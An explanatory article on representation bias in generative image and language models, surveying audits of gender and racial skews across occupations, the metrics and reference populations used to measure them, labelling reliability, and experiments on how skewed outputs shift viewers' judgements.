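# Representation bias in generative AI outputs and the role of diverse human feedback in correcting it

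## What representation bias is and where people shape a model

Representation bias in generative AI is a systematic skew in how often different groups of people appear in a model's outputs and in what roles. It is easiest to see when the prompt leaves these details open. For example, "a photo of a doctor" gives no gender, race or age, so an image generator fills in all three. In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) generated more than a thousand images of "a doctor" with Stable Diffusion XL, a free-to-download generator from 2023, and their classifier labelled 90.7% of them male. Among real doctors in the United States, the share who are women is approaching 40%, according to BMJ Group's *Images do not align with medical workforce statistics*.

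An open prompt asks for a person without stating gender, race or age, and the attributes that the model supplies are its default. A systematic bias is one that isn't due to chance in a single batch of images. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) made a hundred images for each occupation and model they tested, and put the margin of error at about ten percentage points when the true split is even. A model with an even split could therefore produce 57 male doctors in a hundred by chance, but not 91.

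The default person in generated images is not always white, and a small change in wording can change the default. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* compared generated critical-care doctors with the real workforce, in which 45.6% of senior physicians treating adults are non-white. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3.0 came close to that figure, at 43.3% and 40.7%, while DALL-E 3 was far above it, at 90.0%. In December 2025 the British GP Sati Heer-Stavert used ChatGPT to make 24 portraits of doctors, which BMJ Group published. All eight pictures of "an NHS doctor" appeared to show someone from an ethnic minority, and all eight of "a UK doctor" appeared to show someone white, though the two phrases describe largely the same workforce. Eight pictures per phrase is a very small sample, but such a complete split is unlikely to be chance.

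### Three faults

A set of pictures can misrepresent people in three ways, and curing one does little for the others.

Representation bias can leave a group largely missing from a model's outputs. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* examined 4,400 generated images of staff in anaesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care, from trainees to heads of department. People over sixty made up less than 3% of the staff shown, and they appeared mainly as leaders.

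A group can also appear often in some roles and hardly ever in others. Ding and colleagues found that 94.6% of the nurses generated by Stable Diffusion XL were female. A hundred of its doctors and a hundred of its nurses would together include about 104 women and 96 men, so a combined count would hide the imbalance within each job. They also blended the images for each of 40 prompts into one composite face. Their classifier labelled six of the 40 faces as women, including the nurse, the receptionist and the social worker.

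The last fault is caricature, where the group is present but its members all look alike or conform to a stereotype. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, found that Stable Diffusion XL gave nearly every Middle Eastern man a beard, brown skin and traditional dress. They also measured how closely faces of each race resembled one another, on a scale where 1 means identical. Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, averaging 0.61, and white faces the least. *Imagining the Far East* (2025), a study of AI images of East Asian women, treats caricature separately. It distinguishes representation bias (who is shown as the scientist and who as the housekeeper) from "presentation bias", such as showing women as smiling and submissive more often than men. The distinction is useful in practice because a developer who adds twenty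 Middle Eastern doctors to the hundred corrects their absence but makes the caricature more common if all twenty are the same bearded man.

### Harm, and what viewers take away

Researchers on fairness distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives people of jobs, loans, housing or other resources. Representational harm occurs when a system's outputs damage a social group's standing in society by affecting what people believe about it. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) takes the distinction from earlier work by Solon Barocas and colleagues, and illustrates representational harm with an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) says that representational harm often contributes to allocative harm and is also damaging in itself. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) proposes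 a further category, harm to what people come to hope for themselves.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates what a language system does from the harm, which it treats as the real-world effect. By the same reasoning, a count of pictures, such as ninety-one male doctors, cannot establish harm without evidence about viewers. Some such evidence now exists.

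AlDahoul and colleagues showed American participants six AI-generated faces and then asked them to estimate, for example, what percentage of US accountants are men. Some people saw varied sets, others saw uniform sets from the unmodified generator, and a separate group answered without seeing any pictures. Varied sets lowered the biased estimates on all four questions, while uniform sets raised them on three. Telling participants that the pictures came from an AI, or from an artist, made no detectable difference. Participants had to describe each face before making their estimate, which directed their attention to the pattern in a way that seeing an advertisement does not.

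A second experiment, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, comes closer to ordinary scrolling. Researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. Each exposure showed participants three pictures for a second and a half. Before and after seeing the pictures, participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from six real faces of different race and gender. The share of choices going to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, while it fell by about one percentage point in a control group that looked at abstract patterns. How long the shift lasts is unknown.

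Text has similar effects. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), students wrote essays recommending an occupation for the subject of a biography. After working with a language model set up to be biased, 71.4% of them recommended a job that matched the stereotype for the subject's gender, compared with 45.0% in the control group and 39.0% with a neutral model. Students who used the neutral model still favored male-stereotyped occupations, recommending them for about six in ten subjects of either gender.

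In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) had 570 American adults rate job applicants, including a set of real people whom every participant rated. Participants who had also seen AI-generated faces trusted these real candidates less and advanced 72.5% of them to interview, compared with 77.4% among participants who had seen only real faces. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The researchers chose unusually attractive generated faces, so the result concerns beauty rather than a missing gender or race, and typical AI output may have a smaller effect. The study still comes closest to showing that pictures of invented people can affect how real people fare.

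Together, the experiments make a fair case that skewed output briefly shifts people's judgements. None followed participants for months, and Heer-Stavert's worry that patients will come to doubt a doctor who does not match the pictures remains a plausible guess.

### How the models are built

A text-to-image model is trained on a very large collection of pictures paired with text, much of it usually scraped from the web. *Lens* (2026) describes how a Microsoft team recently built such a collection. The team gathered images, some of them synthetic, from public and private sources. Filters then removed files that were broken, small, blurred, watermarked or sexually explicit, and any picture that scored below 3 on an automatic predictor of aesthetic quality. About 800 million images remained. A language model, GPT-4.1, wrote a new caption for each, averaging about 109 words.

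In pretraining, the next stage, the training program adds random noise to a picture and gives the model the noisy version with its caption. The model predicts the change that would lead back towards the clean picture, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. After enough repetitions, the model can start from noise alone. To generate a picture of a doctor, it starts with new random noise and removes it in steps (20 in Lens's normal setting), using the prompt to guide each step. This process is called sampling. One prompt can yield a hundred different doctors because each picture starts from different noise. Video generators work in much the same way on sequences of frames.

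A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, over a huge body of writing. When it writes, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation and picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The doctor picked up", the candidates include "his", "her" and "their", and the default is whichever the model produces most often. *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, a study of how language models assign parental duties, describes a test in which users told ChatGPT to replace neutral pronouns with "he" or "she". ChatGPT tended to use "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses.

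A language model often expands a user's short request into a long description, and the image model receives only that description. The Lens team calls this practice, known as prompt rewriting, standard in modern systems. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, could read the rewritten prompts when they tested DALL-E 3. They entered "a successful person" twenty times. A typical rewrite added a tailored suit, a city office and a luxury watch. None of the twenty rewrites mentioned gender, ethnicity or age, but all twenty pictures showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. The rewriting had supplied a default image of success, and the image model then added a default gender, ethnicity and age.

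In the last stage, developers train the model on human judgement. The company Arena runs a public site where people compare outputs from different models. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used about five million of the site's votes, each a choice between two images, to train a reward model, a program that scores pictures as a stand-in for human preference. They then adjusted image generators to score higher. When they relied on preference scores alone, the scores kept rising while the pictures first stopped improving and then got worse, so they had to add written checklists and detectors for known tricks. Chatbot developers use people's comparisons of written answers in much the same way.

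### Where people come in

At each of these stages somebody makes a choice that can affect who the hundred doctors are.

| People | Where they enter | What they settle for "a photo of a doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Those who made the data: photographers, publishers, caption writers | Before training | Which doctors there are pictures of, and which pictures carry the word "doctor" |
| Developers | Collection, filtering, captioning, prompt rewriting, design of the reward | Which pictures survive the filters, and whether a rewritten prompt mentions gender or race |
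| Raters | Training on preferences, and evaluation | Which of two generated doctors counts as better |
| Users | At the prompt, and through any votes they cast | Whether to leave the doctor's attributes open |
| Outside testers | After release | Whether anyone counts the hundred and publishes the result |

The rows overlap, because Arena's raters are its users and the record of their votes is data that a developer cleans. Ban and colleagues discarded voters they judged careless and prompts they judged poor. Machines have also taken over some of the work. GPT-4.1 wrote the captions for Lens, and a language model answered the checklists in Arena's training. A wider range of people can influence those steps only through the developers who choose the machine and write its instructions.

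Outside testers have the least direct influence on a model. Ding and colleagues at Duke University showed their composite portraits to members of the public. Viewers recognised the bias as well as people who read a table of figures did, and took about a third less time. The portraits help to inform people, but the model's images of doctors will show the same bias unless a developer acts on the findings.

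One proposed remedy for the skew is to bring a wider range of people into these positions. People from a group that the data leaves out can contribute pictures of it, members of a group may notice a caricature that others miss, and raters with different tastes might favor different faces. For raters, the proposal assumes that people from different groups judge pictures differently and that the difference survives when a developer combines millions of votes into a single score.

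Feedback can also introduce a skew. Alvero and colleagues sent 27 generators prompts that never mentioned looks. For all 23 generators with enough rated images, human raters found the faces more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. On both of the researchers' main automated measures, every generator's faces for "White" prompts scored higher on average than its faces for "Black" or "Nigerian" prompts. The measures might be biased towards white faces, but the gap between white and Black faces was much wider in generated images than in photographs. On one measure, it was 0.61 standard deviations in generated images and 0.23 in photographs. The researchers had expected attractive faces partly because developers filter and tune their models towards pictures that people find appealing. They could not show that this was the cause, since a new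 release usually changes the data, the tuning and the architecture together.

The suspicion is still reasonable. Someone shown pictures of two doctors may honestly vote for the better-looking one. Five million votes like that could still push the model towards giving doctors a single kind of face, and no voter would notice, because each saw only two pictures rather than the full hundred.

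## How a skew is measured and against what

In an audit, a tester generates many outputs from open prompts, labels the people in them by group, and compares each group's share with a reference distribution, the mix of groups chosen as the standard. Choosing that standard and knowing whether the labels can be trusted are much harder than counting.

### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with the wording of the prompts. Gupta and Brown wrote five templates, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse", for each of 20 occupations. They generated 20 pictures per template on each model, using the same 20 random seeds throughout. The standard deviation in the share of men across the five templates averaged 9.6 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which they read as growing sensitivity to phrasing. But with only 20 pictures per template,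 chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points if the true split were even, so much of the apparent sensitivity may be noise.

The tester also decides what kind of picture to ask for. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) prompted three generators for people by occupation, by place and by surname. Every prompt also asked for an ID-style portrait of one person facing the camera. This makes faces easier to label, but the results describe only portraits of this kind, and a generator may well produce a different mix of people when asked for a scene of someone at work.

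Audits of video and text follow the same steps. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, asked video generators for "a person" doing 42 everyday things, such as baking or fishing. They made ten clips per prompt and labelled 16 frames per clip. For text, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, asked four language models for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, 10,000 per occupation from three of the models and 1,000 from the fourth. They made each request in a new conversation so a model could not balance one answer against the last. The profiles had fields for gender and ethnicity, so no one had to judge these from faces.

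The number of outputs limits what an audit can detect. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) used 75 prompts with one picture each: 25 for stereotypically male jobs, 25 for stereotypically female jobs and 25 for neither. With 25 pictures, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. That sample is large enough to detect a skew in a model that draws a man 25 times out of 25, but far too small to reliably rank two models that differ by five points.

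### From shares to a score

Suppose a model draws a hundred doctors, of whom 80 belong to group A, 8 to group B, 6 to group C and 6 to group D. The simplest measure of skew is the deviation from equal shares, which is a group's share minus the share it would have if all groups were the same size. With four groups, an equal share is 1/4, so group A's deviation is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55.

Simpson's diversity index is one minus the sum of the squared shares, which is the chance that two outputs picked at random belong to different groups. Here it is 1 − (0.64 + 0.0064 + 0.0036 + 0.0036), or 0.346, and the maximum for four groups is 0.75. Entropy also measures variety, but it runs from 0 when every output shows the same group to 2 when four groups have equal shares. The share of the most common group, here 0.80, is the simplest test for modal output, where a model keeps repeating its most likely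 group.

The table shows how the hundred doctors score against two references. One gives every group an equal share, and the other is an imaginary workforce in which the groups make up 60, 16, 12 and 12 per cent. In the formulas, p is a group's share of the outputs and q is its share of the reference.

| Measure | Formula | Against equal shares | Against the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation of group A | p − q | 0.55 | 0.20 |
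| Total variation distance | ½ Σ abs(p − q) | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Squared error | Σ (p − q)² | 0.404 | 0.054 |
| Simpson's index | 1 − Σ p² | 0.346 (reference 0.75) | 0.346 (reference 0.586) |
| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p | 1.04 (reference 2.00) | 1.04 (reference 1.60) |
| Share of the commonest group | largest p | 0.80 (reference 0.25) | 0.80 (reference 0.60) |

Total variation distance is the fraction of the pictures that would have to be swapped to match the reference. Matching equal shares would mean swapping 55 doctors, and matching the workforce would mean swapping 20. If the workforce were split 80, 8, 6 and 6 per cent, no pictures would need swapping, though they would be no more varied than before.

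Cai and colleagues measure gender skew as the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total. The score runs from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), and 0.5 means three men for every woman. Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of doctors score 0.81 and its pictures of nurses score −0.89. Averaging the two scores would hide both skews, and an overall count hides similar skews in the generator Gen-4. Across all of Contreras's prompts, 46.7% of Gen-4's pictures showed men, but it drew men for 96% of the stereotypically male jobs and 4% of the stereotypically female ones.

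The baseline behind a published score also needs checking. Cai and colleagues define deviation with seven ethnic groups, so the baseline should be one seventh. They report that the deviation for white people fell from 0.69 to 0.64 after developers trained a video model on human preferences. Deviations from equal shares must add up to zero across all the groups, but theirs do so across only the five groups that appeared before training and the four that appeared after it. The baselines must therefore have been one fifth and one quarter. Adding these back to the deviations gives a white share of about 89% both times, so the apparent improvement is mostly an artefact of the change in baseline.

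*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores models by cosine similarity, which treats the two sets of shares as arrows and measures how closely they point the same way. It then rescales the result, and since shares are never negative, no model can score below 50 out of 100. The hundred doctors above would get 81 against equal shares, and a model that drew only group A would still get 75. The scores of 82 to 89 for the eight generators tested are therefore less reassuring than they seem.

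With any of these measures, a tester will miss an absent combination of attributes unless they count combinations. If half the people in a set of images are white women and the other half are Black men, gender and race each look balanced, yet there are no Black women. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, therefore report the largest gap between outputs and reference across a family of groups. By their count, 27 attributes produce over seven billion combined groups, and measuring them all would take about as many pictures as there are people, so they suggest simpler families, such as combinations of two or three attributes.

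Counting shares also misses caricature. To detect it, Mucher and colleagues subtract the average similarity of faces across groups from the average similarity within a group. A large difference means the group's faces resemble one another unusually closely.

### Separating a shift from stereotype exaggeration

A model can show too many men in every job, which is a uniform shift, or it can show male-dominated jobs as more male and female-dominated jobs as more female than they are, which is stereotype exaggeration. A regression can distinguish the two.

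For each occupation, take the real share of women and the model's share. If the model copied the workforce, the two would be equal everywhere. Now suppose that the median occupation is 36% women. A model with a pure upward shift of ten points would turn jobs that are 20, 36 and 60% women into 30, 46 and 70%. A model that exaggerates with a slope of 1.5 would leave the median job alone and turn the other two into 12 and 72%. Van der Linden and colleagues fit a curve that allows for both:

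log(y / (1 − y)) = α + β(x − m)

Here x is the real share, y is the model's share and m is the median real share. The intercept α is the shift at the median occupation, and the slope β is the steepness. The logarithm keeps the predicted share between 0 and 100%, which makes the fitted line an S-shaped curve.

Pooled across four language models, the regression puts women 6.1 points below their real share at the median occupation. Separate regressions for each model put them 7 to 11 points above their real share in three models and below it only in Gemini. A low slope can also be misleading. The models left Black workers out of most occupations altogether, so there was hardly any variation to exaggerate. Their slope was therefore well below parity, which would normally indicate less stereotyping.

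Without this separation, a score can hide a skew, as Contreras's audit shows. His amplification score compares how far the model and the workforce each sit from an even split, then averages the results for male and female jobs. Google's Imagen 4 Fast scored 0.6%, which suggests that it copies the American workforce almost perfectly. But men made up 88% of the people it drew in male jobs, compared with 81% in the workforce, and 24% in female jobs, compared with 17%. The extra seven points moved male jobs further from an even split and female jobs closer to it, so the two errors cancelled out in the average. Samples of 25 are too small to be sure of a seven-point shift, but the formula would hide a real one too.

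Luo and colleagues make a similar distinction using pairs of words such as "rich" and "poor". A model that shows too many white people for both has one default for everything, which they call ignorance. A model that shows too many for "rich" and too few for "poor" associates race with status, which they call discrimination.

### Which reference

Choosing a reference is partly a decision about what pictures of people ought to look like. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) find fairness defined both as equal shares and as real-world proportions. A model can improve by one definition but not the other. In Gupta and Brown's audit, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was on average 29.1 points away from an even gender split, no better than version 1.5 at 28.9. But the average shortfall of women relative to the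 American workforce had shrunk from 27.1 points in version 1.5 to 20.4 in 3 Medium.

Equal shares need no outside data, and they suit tests of what a model produces when the prompt doesn't specify a group. Cai and colleagues defend them on those grounds, as a diagnostic tool and not as a claim about the world. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) goes further and argues that generative AI tools should reflect a fairer future instead of today's biases. Experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues also offer some support, since the varied sets that made viewers' estimates less biased were half men and half women.

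The size of an equal share depends on how many groups the tester divides people into. A group that appears in 20% of the pictures is underrepresented if there are four groups and overrepresented if there are seven. Equal shares also make no sense for some prompts. Jung and colleagues cite Google's Gemini, which produced images of racially diverse German soldiers in 1943.

Comparing a model's outputs with national statistics shows whether the model makes a job look more segregated than it is. Stereotype exaggeration is defined by this comparison. The objection to using national statistics is that a workforce reflects past exclusion. About 5% of American lawyers are Black, and Mucher and colleagues ask whether a generator should reproduce that figure or show something more equal. They leave the answer to the schools and other institutions that buy these systems.

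The measured skew can also depend on which country's labour statistics are used. *BAFIS* (2026) compared image generators with German labour figures and found no excess bias, unlike earlier work that used American figures, though differences in the models may explain part of that. Contreras scored the same pictures against both American and global labour data, and Imagen 4 Fast went from slightly exaggerating stereotypes (0.6%) to slightly reducing them (−2.0%). Job titles can be ambiguous as well. "Cleaner" could mean American janitors, who are 29% women, or maids and housekeepers, who are 89% women, so Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. The choice did not affect the direction of their finding, because the models' cleaners were only 8 to 20% women, below even the janitors' figure.

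Using world population as the reference favors no single country, which seems right for a product that people use everywhere. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) does this and puts the white share of humanity at around 11%. If group A in the worked example were white people, its excess would rise from 55 points to 69. The choice of reference can also change how models compare. Of the three generators in Mucher and colleagues' audit, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from American census data, with an average total variation distance of 0.45 compared with 0.31 for the other two. However, it drew many Asian faces, which would add less to its distance from a world reference. Hardly anybody lives in a place that resembles the world average, and world population figures don't show who does which job. Luo and colleagues therefore use world figures for general prompts and American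 ones for occupations, a mixture they call a practical proxy.

The last option is to let the reference depend on the request. Jung and colleagues point out that a model should not be penalized for showing no women when the prompt asks for a player at the 2022 men's football World Cup. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user declare a target and measure the squared error against it. This is the most sensible choice for a single user, but it makes audits harder to compare, and Nizam and Davis acknowledge that a declared target can itself be biased. Population shares may also be the wrong thing to measure against. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) starts from how members of three disability communities want to be shown, which no census records.

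No single reference suits every purpose, but some findings hold under more than one. A set of doctors that is 91% male has too many men compared with either an even split or the American workforce. A set of nurses that is 95% female is 45 points above an even split but only about eight above the American figure of 87%, so whether it counts as a serious skew depends almost entirely on the reference.

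Smith and colleagues found that audits typically name a target and report how far the outputs are from it, without saying how close is close enough. One study in their survey used a threshold of 5%, and only 8 of 43 occupations fell within that distance of American workforce figures. A threshold that tight requires large samples. A margin of error of five points takes about 385 pictures per occupation, nearly four times what Gupta and Brown generated. Thresholds also raise legal problems in the United States. Mucher and colleagues argue that a public body that required a vendor to meet racial targets could be compelling speech, while one that only published the gaps would face less legal risk.

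### Labelling people who do not exist

A person in a generated image has no ancestry or gender identity, so a label can only record what somebody perceives. Researchers usually check labels with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two labellers on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *EquiSteer* (2026), two people labelling the same portraits reached a kappa of at least 0.98 on gender but only 0.71 to 0.73 on race, which had five categories.

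Software agrees with a human labeller slightly less than a second person does. Mucher and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label their images by race, and two members of the team labelled a sample of 300. The two people agreed with each other at 0.786 and with Gemini at 0.715 on average. Agreement dropped to 0.463 for the Hispanic category, mostly because labellers differed over whether a face was Hispanic or white. Luo and colleagues left the category out, arguing that Hispanic people vary so much in appearance that sorting them by sight would mean relying on stereotypes. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labelled people in a large web-scraped set of images, found that human labellers and a classifier tended to confuse the same racial groups. This suggests that many faces are ambiguous and that better software would help only to a limited extent.

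Accuracy figures for the same classifier can differ widely. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) generated faces from prompts that named a race and a gender, then checked whether three classifiers identified them correctly. FairFace and CLIP were right about race 95 to 96% of the time and about gender more than 99% of the time, while DeepFace was right 88% and 93% of the time. Luo and colleagues tested CLIP on a thousand generated images labelled by ten people, and it was right on only 71% for race and 38% for age. CLIP may have been set up differently in the two tests. Faces generated from prompts that name a race and gender are also probably more typical of their group than faces from an open prompt, so the higher figures may overstate the classifiers' accuracy.

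Random classifier errors make a lopsided gender split look less skewed. If a classifier mislabels 7% of men and 7% of women, a set with 91 men will appear to have about 85. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, and a hand check of 50 images found two disagreements, so random error is unlikely to have created the male majority they report. Errors distort the counts for small groups much more. If a classifier wrongly puts 5% of group A's 80 doctors into group D, the count for group D rises from 6 to 10.

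An audit can detect a skew only among the categories it counts. Van der Linden and colleagues, Luo and colleagues and Contreras all count only men and women, so none could detect that non-binary people were missing. The American labour statistics do not record non-binary workers either. Those statistics can also count a worker as both white and Hispanic, whereas the language models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their characters. Part of the 31-point average shortfall of white workers that van der Linden and colleagues report must therefore come from this difference in labelling.

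Subtler stereotypes are even harder to label automatically. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), human and software ratings correlated at 0.84 for bias involving race, gender, profession or age, but only at 0.51 to 0.60 for other kinds of bias.

Nizam and Davis measure skin tone rather than infer race from faces. Their software finds the face, calculates an angle from its colour values and uses that angle to assign the skin to one of six types on the Fitzpatrick scale. Dermatologists devised the scale to classify how skin reacts to sunlight, and it distinguishes light skin more finely than dark. Shadows and lighting can also distort the measurement. The results can't be compared with workforce figures, because labour statistics count people by race. Still, skin tone can reveal differences that racial labels miss. In Mucher and colleagues' audit, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the generator furthest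 from the census on race, produced the darkest and most varied skin tones. Imagen 4 Fast, which was much closer to the census, produced the lightest and most uniform.

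## Who appears when the prompt does not say

*Stable Bias* (Luccioni et al., 2023) and *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi et al., 2023) found that image generators such as Stable Diffusion overrepresented white people and men by default in images of people at work. Both studies used English prompts.

Audits from 2025 and 2026 cover newer models, more languages and written text, and they no longer always find that models default to a white man. One image generator draws mostly female surgeons, and one language model makes nearly all its biologists Asian. But most models still produce much the same kind of person each time they are given a particular job title.

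### Men and women at work

Nurses are the most extreme case. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) asked six image generators for portraits of nurses, surgeons, paramedics, cardiologists and hospital directors, and none of the 3,000 nurses was a man. Anyone can download the six models, so the researchers could run them on their own machines with no company rewriting the prompts. For each job, they used five wordings: a plain "portrait", or one described as aesthetic, beautiful, corporate or neutral. Each model made 100 pictures per job and wording, and the researchers sorted all 15,000 into men and women by eye.

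Cardiologists were mostly men in all six models. The table gives the percentage of men in the other three jobs, averaged over the five wordings.

| Model | Surgeon | Hospital director | Paramedic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 100 | 85 | 100 |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 100 | 43 | 93 |
| Qwen-Image | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 92 | 85 | 67 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 97 | 82 | 63 |
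| FLUX.1-dev | 23 | 17 | 9 |

FLUX.1-dev reversed the usual pattern and drew mostly women in all three jobs. Its nurses were still all female, so it did not correct the absence of men in nursing, the one job where they were missing.

Small changes in wording shifted some of these figures substantially. Men made up 67% of FLUX.1-dev's surgeons in "corporate" portraits and 5% in "beautiful" ones. The share of men among Stable Diffusion 3.5's paramedics ranged from 21% to 94%. Qwen-Image's figures hardly changed, except that "beautiful" lowered the share of men among its paramedics to 67%. An average over wordings can therefore describe a mix that no single prompt would produce.

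*BAFIS* covered far more jobs, with fewer pictures of each. It used five image generators and prompts in English and German to produce 21,140 pictures of 151 occupations. The gender skew was stronger within some sectors than across all jobs combined. Overall, DALL-E 3 drew men and women about equally, FLUX.1-dev again leaned towards women, and the other three drew somewhat more than 55% men. With English prompts, however, 86% of construction and maintenance workers were men and 72% of health and social care workers were women. With German prompts, those shares were 70% and 59%, but the prompts included explicitly feminine job titles such as "Buchhalterin" (female accountant), which would add women to male-dominated jobs if the team counted them there.

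The team also worked sector by sector when it compared the models' output with German labour statistics, and it found no excess bias. Four of the five models depicted the technical and engineering sector as less male than it is. These results offer limited reassurance, because a sector total can hide opposite skews in the jobs within it.

Language models also tend to settle on one gender per job, though not always the expected one. The fullest evidence comes from profiles of American workers that van der Linden and colleagues collected from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. The researchers report more than 1.5 million profiles, but their listed sample sizes add up to about 1.27 million. In DeepSeek and Mistral, every profile for the typical occupation had the same gender. In GPT-4, one gender made up more than 90% of profiles in 31 of the 41 occupations. Gemini was the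 most varied, but one gender still passed 90% in 20 occupations. On the entropy scale, where an even split between two genders scores 1, real American occupations average 0.66, while the models averaged between 0.15 (Mistral) and 0.45 (Gemini).

Some of these uniform answers run against the stereotype. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model gave most of the jobs to the gender that is the minority in the real workforce. Twenty of the 27 turned a mostly male occupation into a mostly female one. Women are 23% of American chefs, but the four models made 59% to 100% of chefs women. Three of the four also made most doctors women, while Stable Diffusion XL, in the audit by Ding and colleagues, made nine in ten doctors men. Anyone who used a language model to write a doctor's biography and an image generator to illustrate it could easily get a woman in the text and a man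 in the picture.

Gemini reversed the real gender majority most often, in ten occupations. Women are 20% of American software developers but 85% of Gemini's, and 15% of engineers but 78% of Gemini's. Van der Linden and colleagues see this as a sign of deliberate tuning towards diversity, but they cite Google's 2024 account of what went wrong with Gemini's image generator, so the explanation remains a guess for text. Women's share of Gemini's developers is 35 points above an even split, which is further from even than their real share, at 30 points below.

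The reversals favored women mainly in professions such as engineering, software and biology. Manual jobs still went mostly to men, who were most overrepresented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. The models stereotyped who held each job, but the salaries they assigned showed almost no gender difference. In the occupations with usable figures, American men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women in the same job, but three of the four models typically gave both the same salary.

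### Race and skin tone

Image models still show white people most often when the prompt doesn't specify race. *BAFIS* used software to sort the faces in generated images into four groups: white, Black, Asian and Indian. When the prompts gave job titles in English, 43% of DALL-E 3's faces were white, compared with 68% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 70% for Midjourney 6.1, 87% for FLUX.1-dev and 91% for Playground 2.5. Switching to German raised the white share in every model except Playground, with the largest increase in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, from 68% to 97%. *BAFIS* compared its results with German statistics only for gender, so it didn't check the racial shares against them.

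Language models err in the opposite direction. Averaged over the 41 occupations, the profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected had a white share 31 percentage points below American statistics, partly because the two sources label Hispanic people differently. The Black share was 9 points too low, the Hispanic share 17 points too high and the Asian share 12 points too high. Some occupations had much larger gaps. Hispanic people were overrepresented among housekeepers by about 48 points across the four models. The Asian share was 87 points too high among Mistral's biologists and 82 points too high among DeepSeek's librarians.

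Gemini's profiles were racially varied but still misrepresented the workforce. The racial mix within its occupations had an average entropy of 1.26, close to the 1.32 in the real workforce, while the other three models scored between 0.62 and 0.83. Yet at the median occupation, Gemini's share of white characters was 44 percentage points below the real share, the largest shortfall of the four models. It also made 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96% of its cooks Hispanic.

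The weakening of the white default has brought little benefit to Black people. A shortfall of 9 points is much smaller than one of 31, but Black workers start from a much lower share, and the shortfall removes them almost entirely from many occupations. In GPT-4 they appear mainly as security guards and bus drivers. In *BAFIS*, Black faces made up 16% of DALL-E 3's English pictures and between 4% and 8% in the other four models. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's German pictures they made up 0.5%.

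### Why the averages and the regression disagree

The audit of workers' profiles gives two sets of figures for the same skews. Both are in percentage points relative to American statistics.

| Group | Average gap over 41 occupations | Regression gap at the median occupation |
|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 |

One occupation with a gap of 80 points contributes as much to the average as twenty with a gap of 4. The regression gap comes from the fitted curve at the median occupation, so it describes a typical job but doesn't show how far off a model is for other jobs.

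The language models' average gap for Asian workers is +12, but three of the four models show too few Asian people in an ordinary job and far too many in certain scientific and professional ones. A few large gaps can produce a positive average even when most occupations have too few Asian workers. If 35 occupations fell short by 4 points and 6 ran over by 80, for example, the average gap would be +8. Asian workers make up about 4% of the median occupation. Mistral's curve gives roughly 0.3% at that point, a gap of −4.1, although the same model showed mostly Asian biologists. GPT-4 and DeepSeek also fall slightly short at the median, and only Gemini is well above the actual share, by 12.6 points.

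The figures for women are harder to reconcile. Gemini made developers and engineers mostly female, yet the regression puts women's share of its profiles 7.6 points below their real share. The fitting method seems to explain the mismatch. For their main results, van der Linden and colleagues used a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations that would otherwise strongly influence the fit. It puts women at 28% of Gemini's median occupation. They also report an ordinary regression on the same data, which puts women at about 37%, one point above their real share. The robust regression presumably gave less weight to the occupations Gemini reversed.

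The pooled result for women, 6.1 points below parity, probably has the same origin, because the four models' separate shifts average about 5 points above parity. The plain average over occupations, which has women slightly overrepresented, is a safer description. But it still hides the main fact about these profiles, that most occupations are nearly all women or nearly all men.

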